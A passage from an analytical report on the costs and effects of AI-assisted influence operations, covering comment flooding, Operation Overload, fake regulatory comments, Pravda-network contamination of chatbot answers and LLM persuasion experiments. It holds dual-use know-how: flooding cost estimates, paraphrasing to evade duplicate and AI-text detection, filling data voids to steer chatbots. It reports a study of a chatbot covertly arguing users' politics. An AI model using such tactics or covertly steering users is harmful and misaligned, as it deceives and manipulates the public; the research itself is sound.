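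The cost therefore depends on the size of the discussion. Suppose a local dispute attracts 200 genuine posts a day and a national one attracts two million. To make up 90% of all posts, an operation would need 1,800 false posts a day in the local dispute and 18 million in the national one. Generating a post that nobody reviews costs 0.015 cents. If each account costs ten cents and makes 60 posts, that adds 0.17 cents per post. At those prices, flooding the local dispute costs about $3 a day and flooding the national one about $33,000. If people wrote the posts at ten cents each, the daily costs would be $183 and $1.8 million.

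With cheap text, a government can afford even the national flood, but accounts are a harder problem. The local flood uses up 30 accounts a day and the national one 300,000, which would be hard to obtain and even harder to hide. Genuine users can also raise the cost by posting more, since the government needs nine more false posts to offset each genuine one.

King and colleagues estimate that 212 million of China's fabricated posts appear on commercial sites each year, among about 80 billion social media posts in total, or about one in 380. (The study's figure of one in 178 counts all 448 million fabricated posts, including those on government sites.) A share this small could crowd out discussion only in particular places at particular times. The bursts fit that explanation, and so does the fact that more than half the posts are on government websites, where they make up a much larger share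 of the comments.

### Whether ranking defeats a flood

Most large platforms rank posts, and a post from an unknown account with no likes usually ends up near the bottom. A sceptic can therefore object that most posts in a flood go unseen and crowd out nothing.

The formula can include this. If the platform shows a false post only *q* times as often as a genuine one, the operator needs:

*F* = *sR*/(*q*(1 − *s*))

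When *q* is 1%, reaching a 90% share takes 900 false posts for every genuine one. Ranking therefore makes both floods a hundred times as expensive. The local flood would cost about $330 a day, which is still affordable, and the national one would cost $3.3 million a day.

A flood on Russian Twitter gives the objection some support. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, an unknown attacker used 25,860 fake accounts to send 440,793 tweets into discussions of the result. Kurt Thomas, Chris Grier and Vern Paxson found in their 2012 analysis that Twitter's ranking of search results by relevance reduced the attack's effect on people looking for election news. At the prices used above, the accounts and text for that attack would cost less than $3,000 today.

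Ranking protects some places less than others. Replies appear beneath posts that already have an audience, and King and colleagues point out that Weibo users with few followers can be influential by commenting on popular accounts. Some hashtag pages and searches list the newest posts first. A search for an obscure official or a small town may return so few genuine posts that false ones fill the page however the platform ranks them. The same can happen in communities that use a language with few speakers online. Ranking does not protect an institution that must read every submission it receives. Operators can also buy likes and views to move their posts up. The objection is therefore strongest for the main feeds of large platforms and weakest for small discussions, which are also the cheapest to flood.

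### Tests of whether flooding works

Roberts ran one of the few statistical tests, using Chinese newspapers. She collected 82,972 articles that 17 provincial papers published in 2012 and identified 28 themes in the stories the papers took from Xinhua, the state news agency. For 1,450 representative articles, she counted how many papers had printed nearly the same text. Articles on the most traditional propaganda themes appeared in about ten papers on average, while the average entertainment story appeared in fewer than one other paper. She then took ten random strings of fifteen characters from each article and searched for them on Google.

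Phrases printed in more newspapers were much more likely to appear elsewhere online, both in China and abroad. Part of this result is automatic, because a general Google search also finds the newspapers' own websites. That can't explain matches on Blogspot, an American blogging site that China blocks, although important stories may attract both newspapers and bloggers. The test does not show that people discussed other subjects less, which they must do for flooding to work as censorship.

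Her research on friction provides indirect evidence that hiding posts reduces discussion. She studied social media posts about 120 self-immolations by Tibetans between 2011 and 2013. Chinese censors delete less at weekends, and self-immolations at weekends set off more posts than those on weekdays. The difference remained after she accounted for the person's age, whether they were a monk, and the time since the last self-immolation. People apparently write more about an event when earlier posts stay online for longer. A flood could discourage discussion in the same way, but its effect is probably weaker than that of deletion, because people can still find a buried post.

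None of this research measures what people came to believe. Roberts told Chen that her book covers access to information, and that she could not say much about how censorship affects opinion or action.

### Repetition and paraphrase

A large volume of posts can also persuade readers. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and repetition can make them think that more people agree with it. Both copypasta and a language model's paraphrases provide this repetition, but the paraphrases are less obviously from a single source.

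Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared copypasta, the same text posted repeatedly, with AI paraphrases of it in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They took copypasta from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 election and the other that elites planned the Covid-19 pandemic. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied but changed the meaning little. In the summer of 2024, they showed 1,200 Americans copypasta, paraphrases or unrelated posts.

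The table gives the estimated differences between groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. Participants rated belief on a six-point scale.

| Outcome | Copypasta compared with control | Paraphrases compared with control | Paraphrases compared with copypasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived public agreement | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
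| Willingness to share | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Only two of these nine intervals exclude zero. Paraphrases made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's general claim, and copypasta made people less willing to share the post. All three direct comparisons between paraphrases and copypasta are consistent with no difference, so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better. The evidence for the effect on perceived public agreement is also modest, because the p-value is 0.022 and the study tested several outcomes.

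In an additional analysis, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The campaign supplied seven of the ten posts that each participant saw in the copypasta and paraphrase groups. Few real operations are likely to supply that much of what a person reads. Participants also recognized that the posts were meant to persuade them, rating that intent on a six-point scale at 5.1 for copypasta and 5.2 for paraphrases. On the other hand, they saw the posts in a single sitting, and many already knew the claims. Dash and colleagues expect repetition over weeks to have larger effects, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

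Paraphrasing is more clearly useful for avoiding detection, because it can get around searches for duplicate posts. Dash and colleagues tested five programs for detecting machine-written text on the election posts, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Paraphrasing can therefore help an operator fill a hashtag even if the posts persuade nobody, because more of them may stay online.

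## Flooding fact-checkers, public consultations and chatbots

Some institutions have to review what they are sent and can't skip it the way a reader can scroll past a false post. A fact-checker can't tell that a tip is worthless without looking at it, and an American agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives. An operator can therefore tie up their staff even if the fake submissions don't outnumber the genuine ones.

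### What an item costs each side

Suppose an operator sends a regulator 10,000 letters of about 500 words, all worded differently. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, a 500-token prompt and a 700-token letter cost about 0.094 cents, so the batch costs $9.40. If an official who costs the agency $30 an hour spends five minutes on each letter, reading them all takes 833 hours and costs $25,000, more than 2,600 times what the operator spent.

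When people wrote every letter, the costs of writing and reading one were much closer. At Musser's average wage of $5.47 an hour, a letter that took half an hour to write would have cost $2.74, slightly more than the $2.50 of official time needed to read it. Form letters were always cheap to copy, but an agency can group identical letters and read just one. A language model helps the operator mainly by varying the wording, so an official has to read each letter to find out that it adds nothing new.

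The agency can use a model too. Providers charge less for input than for output, so reading letters is cheaper than writing them. Using Luna to summarize all 10,000 letters in 100 tokens each would cost the agency about $2.60. The operator keeps its advantage only where a person has to judge each item, either because the law requires it or because missing an important one would have serious consequences.

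### Operation Overload

Since at least August 2023, a Russian operation has been sending its own fakes to the people most likely to expose them. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024), by researchers at the Finnish company CheckFirst and the London nonprofit Reset Tech, named the operation and draws on 221 emails collected from 20 organisations. It also reports that fake accounts on X had approached more than 800 organisations. The senders posed as concerned citizens and asked the recipients to check a story, usually with links to Telegram. They wrote from Monday to Friday, except on Western bank holidays.

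The operation seems intended to gain publicity as well as to waste fact-checkers' time. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see the outlet's work. Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets about roughly 50 of the fakes. If each article took half a working day, the total was 1,000 hours, or 20 hours for each fake. Much of that work was duplicated, since some fakes attracted dozens of articles.

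Estimates of the number of emails are uncertain. CheckFirst's September 2024 update, *Operation Overload*, put the total at around 71,000 since January. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports the researchers' later estimate of up to 170,000 emails sent to more than 240 recipients since September 2024. The summary of CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report gives over 700 recorded emails for the same period. Multiplying 700 by 240 gives 168,000, so the 170,000 estimate probably assumes that every recipient got every email.

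Even on that assumption, each organisation received roughly 700 emails in about eight months. Staff would spend about 12 hours in total if they deleted each email after a minute, but 350 hours if they spent half an hour on each. The harm depends mostly on whether staff recognise the emails.

AI helped the operation grow, but AI-generated text contributed little to that growth. The researchers found 230 different fakes from the year to June 2024 and 587 from the eight months to May 2025, nearly four times as many a month. Operators made most of the newer ones with AI tools, including image generators and voice cloning. Gilbert notes, however, that the text of the emails was not AI-generated. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study of several operations including Overload, found that AI had increased their speed and scale while the quality of their material stayed low.

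The Operation Overload emails were so alike that fact-checkers learned to ignore them. In SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE*, the Serbian fact-checker Vesna Radojević says each email had the same sensational words, attached photographs and many links. Once fact-checkers in southeast Europe had warned one another, the emails wasted much less of their time. A language model could vary the wording for almost nothing, but the links would still make the emails recognizable.

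Journalists who ignore such emails will also miss some honest sources. Atanasova and colleagues advise journalists to be wary of unsolicited messages about Ukraine or Russia and to verify unknown senders before engaging with them. A real witness with a new Gmail account and a link to a Telegram video would look much like one of the operation's invented citizens, and might have good reasons to stay anonymous.

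Platforms can raise the operation's costs by removing its accounts and posts. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the London research institute ISD, found that X removed 73% of a sample of the operation's posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90%, and the remaining posts attracted little real engagement. The operators carried on, and Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) reports that they had been targeting German state elections since June 2026. Their persistence is weak evidence of success, because an operation whose clients judge it by its output can continue without an audience.

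ISD recommends that journalists report on Overload only if it attracts real engagement or changes its tactics, or if large datasets reveal patterns that help people detect it. Limiting coverage this way denies the operators publicity, but also means fewer people will find a correction when they look for one.

### The net neutrality comments

American agencies must invite public comments on most proposed regulations, and courts expect them to respond to the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

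An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents per comment. The money went to "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that the investigation found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

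Another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. A student could hardly have paid 49 cents for each, so generating and submitting comments must already have been very cheap. The industry group was paying for names that were supposed to belong to real supporters. A language model would not have supplied those names, so it would have saved the group little.

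The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. They came from both sides, and the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already supported repeal. The FCC's response also drew on very few individual comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that matched about 1,200 comments to the agency's responses.

Their own study covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They grouped near-identical comments. Agencies had responded to between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency, but to only about 18% of individual comments. Around 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. Where agencies changed or added provisions, they adopted the wording of 11% to 26% of the related comments. These figures are approximate because language models did most of the labelling. They suggest that mass campaigns have not stopped agencies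 from finding useful comments, but most of the study period predates models as cheap as today's.

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments, but not the number of comments. Journalists still report the totals, and inflating them used to require no text. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found that anyone who attached a file to a comment could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to the total. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a change to federal grant rules when the real figure was about 164,000. On 4 September 2026, the government removed the form's question about how many people a commenter represented.

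### Effort as a sign of sincerity

Officials have a reason to count letters even when the law does not require it. Residents will write only if the outcome matters more to them than the effort of writing, so each letter is evidence of how much its writer cares. When writing takes almost no effort, a letter is evidence of at most a slight preference. If one firm can send thousands of letters under other people's names, a letter is not evidence that the person named on it has any preference at all.

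In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District in southern California voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. An agenda item usually attracts no more than a handful, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, credited the emails with "turning the tide" because the staff were not used to such numbers. Even if every email was genuine, the senders made up about one in 850 of the district's 17 million residents.

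Some of the emails were probably not genuine. One thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that the agency had written. A spokesperson says in Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fake emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

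It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign and says the firm contacted more than half a million people from its database. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The vote was 7–5, so the emails could have changed the outcome, but the case is better evidence of false names than of AI-written text. The same is true of a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area that used a platform called Speak4. In *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the Sierra Club, which supports stricter air rules, cites newspaper reporting that at least ten of the campaign's emails used people's names without their consent.

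Agencies can make mass submissions less useful by grouping comments by argument. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes counting form letters as a measure of public interest but not as independent technical evidence. An extra letter then helps the sender only if it makes a new point, and current models are not very good at producing new points. When Spangher and colleagues asked models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of it matched what real commenters had raised, and it contained fewer citations and less personal experience than real comments. They did not ask the models to invent experiences, which a dishonest sender could do.

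Grouping comments by argument does little harm to honest writers unless the software overlooks an unusual point. Some agencies already use AI for related work. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether commenters support a rule. This creates a legal risk, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and generally can't explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

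Filters based on the text itself are a poor alternative:

- **Length:** the researchers behind *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) left out 10,452 comments of less than two pages because such comments rarely contain much evidence. Individuals had written about 80% of them. An agency that did the same would exclude mostly ordinary citizens, while a model could write two pages for less than a fifth of a cent.
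- **Signs of AI writing:** Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that about 18% of the text in financial consumer complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024. Many people with real grievances use a model to help them write.

Identity checks make it more expensive to submit comments under false names. The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments. If it required phone verification, at the average American price of 26 cents, 20,000 false comments would cost $5,200 to verify, compared with less than $20 to generate the text. That might stop a student, but Broadband for America's campaign paid nearly twice as much per comment in 2017. Honest residents would also have to verify their phones, and some would decide not to comment.

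### The Pravda network and chatbots

People who flood the web to influence a chatbot want their text to be among the pages that the model learns from or finds when it searches for an answer. Researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing this. The network is a large group of websites that mostly republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages. Operation Overload's emails linked to some of these sites.

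According to Gilbert, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that Russian networks were producing at least three million AI-generated articles a year and that these were contaminating chatbots' answers. At Luna's prices, generating three million articles would cost about $4,200 if the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each. The Social Design Agency's plan for 500 rounds of "training" AI platforms suggests that at least one Russian contractor also aims to contaminate chatbots' answers.

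NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles.

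Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. These references tended to appear in answers about narrow claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed them to such gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

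The two audits differ far more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they cited the sites. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since NewsGuard based all of its questions on the network's false claims, and a third of them asked the chatbot to help spread those claims. Neither audit shows that the articles changed what a model learned in training. A link shows only that the chatbot found the page in a search, and the chatbot could have picked up the claims it repeated from many other Russian sources. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

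Data voids also explain how a flood could influence a chatbot's answers without affecting its training. If no reliable page discusses a claim, the chatbot's search may find only a Pravda page. As with searches on social media, the easiest voids to fill are on obscure subjects and in languages with few news sites.

AI companies can block known Pravda sites, but new ones cost little. The Social Design Agency set up its fake news brands for about $28 each. Favouring established outlets is harder to get around, because an operator must then build a reputation or pay to use another outlet's. This preference also makes honest new outlets harder to find, especially small ones in less widely spoken languages.

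Fact-checkers can fill a data void by publishing a reliable page about the false claim, but this conflicts with ISD's advice not to give Overload's fakes more attention. A short correction that search engines can find, but that newsrooms do not promote, would partly meet both aims, though it would still take up the staff time that the operation set out to waste.

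## What targeted persuasion achieves and what it costs

Unlike flooding, targeted persuasion has to change people's minds. Researchers have run large experiments on three ways a language model might help with this, which are writing a better message, tailoring it to the reader, and holding a conversation. Conversation adds the most and tailoring the least. But researchers paid participants in nearly all of these experiments, whereas an influence operation first has to get strangers' attention.

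### Better messages

*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans. The real propaganda was six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each subject, working from a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. Respondents said whether they agreed with claims from the articles, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

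| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

With light editing, there was no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3 and the original propagandists. The 52.7% figure overstates what an editor could add, because the researchers used respondents' answers to pick the best articles, while an operator would have to guess which ones would work. Respondents also answered right after reading, and most of the claims concerned events abroad that they may have known little about. Some who agreed may have accepted a fact that was new to them, which is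 easier than giving up a settled opinion.

Editing is affordable for an article with many readers. Five minutes of an employee's time costs 46 cents at Musser's average wage. Spread over 1,000 readers, that is less than a twentieth of a cent each, but a message to one person costs the full 46 cents to edit.

### Fitting the message to the reader

Microtargeting means adapting a message to what the sender knows about each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested it on 8,587 Americans, most of whom read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had just written. To tailor a message, GPT-4 used one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. Across four political issues, untailored messages raised support by an average of 6.2 percentage points and tailored ones by 4.8, a gap small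 enough to be due to chance. Giving the model more facts made no clear difference.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that British readers rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched how open the readers were to new experiences. The effect was smaller when ChatGPT had rewritten the advertisements. Simchon and colleagues estimate that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but this counts people whose rating of an advertisement would cross the middle of a scale, which does not show that they would change their views.

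This difference in what the studies measured is central to the dispute. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had used data too crude to work, and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that real campaigns have demographic data but seldom have psychological data. They added that their experiment measured changes in attitude, unlike several studies Teeny and Matz cited. They accepted that richer data or better models might still produce a gain.

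Larger experiments have since found a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. Some chatbots knew the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the researchers had also trained others on personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data made it about 5% more effective. Such data is therefore worth little extra money to an operator.

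*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites another result that seems to favour personalisation, an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was talking to. But that comparison doesn't test whether a tailored message outperforms an untailored one.

Wrong information about a reader can weaken a message more than correct information strengthens it. When Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false facts about the reader, the message moved opinions by 3.1 points, half as much as an untailored one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly found that wrongly personalised appeals for donations did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised ones did better in only one. If correct facts add 0.43 points and false ones subtract 3.1, tailoring improves on a generic message, on average, only when the operator's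 data are right for at least 88% of the people it contacts. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of experiment.

Knowing the audience can also help an operator choose whom to approach, which matters more than adapting the words. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for participants overall. All these experiments compared messages in fluent English, so they don't measure how much a foreign operator gains from more fluent text, a gain that requires no personal data.

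Where tailoring does work, warning people about it may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### Holding a conversation

A conversation lets a chatbot answer objections as they arise. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%.

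*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. Neither a tailored message nor a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. But the effects averaged only 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. A 41% gain on a three-point effect is about 1.2 points, which the experiments would probably have missed.

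The chatbots that gave people the most facts, or apparent facts, were the most persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument to suit the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

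Small models can also persuade. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most promising of a dozen possible replies, which raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The training used more than 56,000 conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after. Few operators could collect that kind of data.

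*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

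| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Much of the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It typically answered within a second and wrote 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

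This limits what a covert persona can gain, because an account posing as an ordinary person would give itself away if it answered every message instantly with 300 words. At a human pace, it would no longer be more persuasive than coached debaters, but it would still be about twice as persuasive as a random online worker, who is probably the closest match in the table to a troll farm employee.

The AI also increased donations in another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

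Views of well-known candidates appear harder to change than views of policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat shifted American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In those experiments, participants talked about politics because researchers had asked them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for their own tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it was relevant, and at most once per conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly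 persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The 21 points and the AI's 13.9 in the comparison with debaters are in different units. Velez and colleagues counted the share of people on each side of the question, and a modest change in attitudes can move many people past the midpoint. On their five-point attitude scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or 12% of the scale's range, so the two studies agree closely on the effect of one conversation.

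On a standardised measure of attitudes, the open conversation had 10.6 times the effect of the covert arguments (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034). Several differences between the two treatments contributed to the gap:

- **Exposure:** 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Adjusting for people who never received the argument doubles the covert effect, to 0.068.
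- **Timing:** the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the adjusted covert effect was 0.14.
- **Length:** the open conversation was still 2.6 times as effective as that. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 212 words in the open conversation and 54 in a covert one.

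This breakdown is approximate because people whose conversations offered a recent opening may differ from the rest. Receiving more arguments did not close the gap either. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as the lowest third, but their views did not shift any more.

The experiment resembles a chatbot company steering its own customers more than a troll farm, which can't give instructions to the chatbots people already use. An operator who built a new chatbot would have to attract users. Velez and colleagues paid people up to $32 each over the eight weeks just to use theirs. At one changed opinion per hundred people, that comes to as much as $3,200 per changed opinion. A company that already has millions of users would avoid this expense but might lose customers, since the covert group was more likely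 to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

### The price of a changed opinion

If it costs *a* to get one person into a conversation and *k* to hold it, and a share *e* of people change their opinion as a lasting result, then:

cost per changed opinion = (*a* + *k*) / *e*

The conversation itself is very cheap, so nearly all the money goes on getting people's attention. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, six replies of about 300 words cost roughly half a cent, including the charge for processing the conversation again before each reply.

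*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including five cents for the model. Offering a $1 reward brought the total down to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39.

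The estimate of the effect comes from a survey experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A chatbot raised support by about 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later, and a video of a teacher had about the same effect. Dividing the recruitment costs by 5% gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with the paper's estimate of $100 for video advertising.

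That comparison depends on discounting the video's effect but not the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive outside it. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The table shows the cost per changed opinion when the same discounts apply to both methods.

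| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Full survey effect | 14% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
| Chatbot, Meta with $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Meta without reward | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

Advertising is cheaper than any of the chatbot options as long as it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect, even if the chatbot keeps all of its own. Applying the same discount to both probably discounts chatbots too much, because a person who chooses to answer one is more attentive than a person waiting for a video to start. The true cost of a chatbot probably lies between the undiscounted figure and the 14% figure, well above $7.

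The $53 figure includes people who typed only one message. Counting only those who wrote at least two raises it to $73.

Models have improved since. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Doubling a chatbot's effect would halve its cost per changed opinion, but the chatbot would still be more expensive than advertising at the experts' median discount.

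A chatbot can persuade people for much less money than a human can. Suppose an operator spends $2.59 to recruit each person, as in the campaign with the $1 reward. Paying an employee Musser's average wage for a 14-minute conversation would add $1.28. If that employee persuades as well as a random online worker, the operator pays $82 for every 100 points of movement on the agreement scale, equivalent to moving one person from complete disagreement to complete agreement. With the AI from the 2026 experiments, the same movement costs $19, or $27 if the AI keeps to a human pace.

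If the AI were only as persuasive as the employee, the figure would be $56. Cheaper labour therefore accounts for less than half of the saving, and better persuasion for the rest. These figures are based on effects measured immediately, so lasting change would cost more.

### Paid participants and strangers

All these prices assume that the people an operator approaches would respond like the people in the experiments. Most would not respond at all. In Chen and colleagues' campaign with the $1 reward, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (one in 113) wrote at least two messages. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423 (about one in 1,100). Those who enrolled were more politically engaged and more often Democrats than voters in general.

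People who do respond may also be harder to persuade than regular survey-takers. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested openly persuasive chatbot conversations about basic income on Prolific. These conversations shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among voters recruited by email. The two groups differed in other ways, including the months the voters had spent with the chatbot, but the comparison suggests that Prolific results overstate the effect even on other paid volunteers. Chen and colleagues likewise found that people recruited through Meta's advertisements engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did.

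Some evidence supports applying the experiments' results more widely. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over people was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that said it was human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI, so an operator may not need to hide that its chatbot is an AI.

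None of this shows how people react when a stranger starts arguing with them about politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most experiments make participants see the messages and don't examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate. Someone who resents being approached can close the window, and an experiment that counts only completed conversations will miss them.

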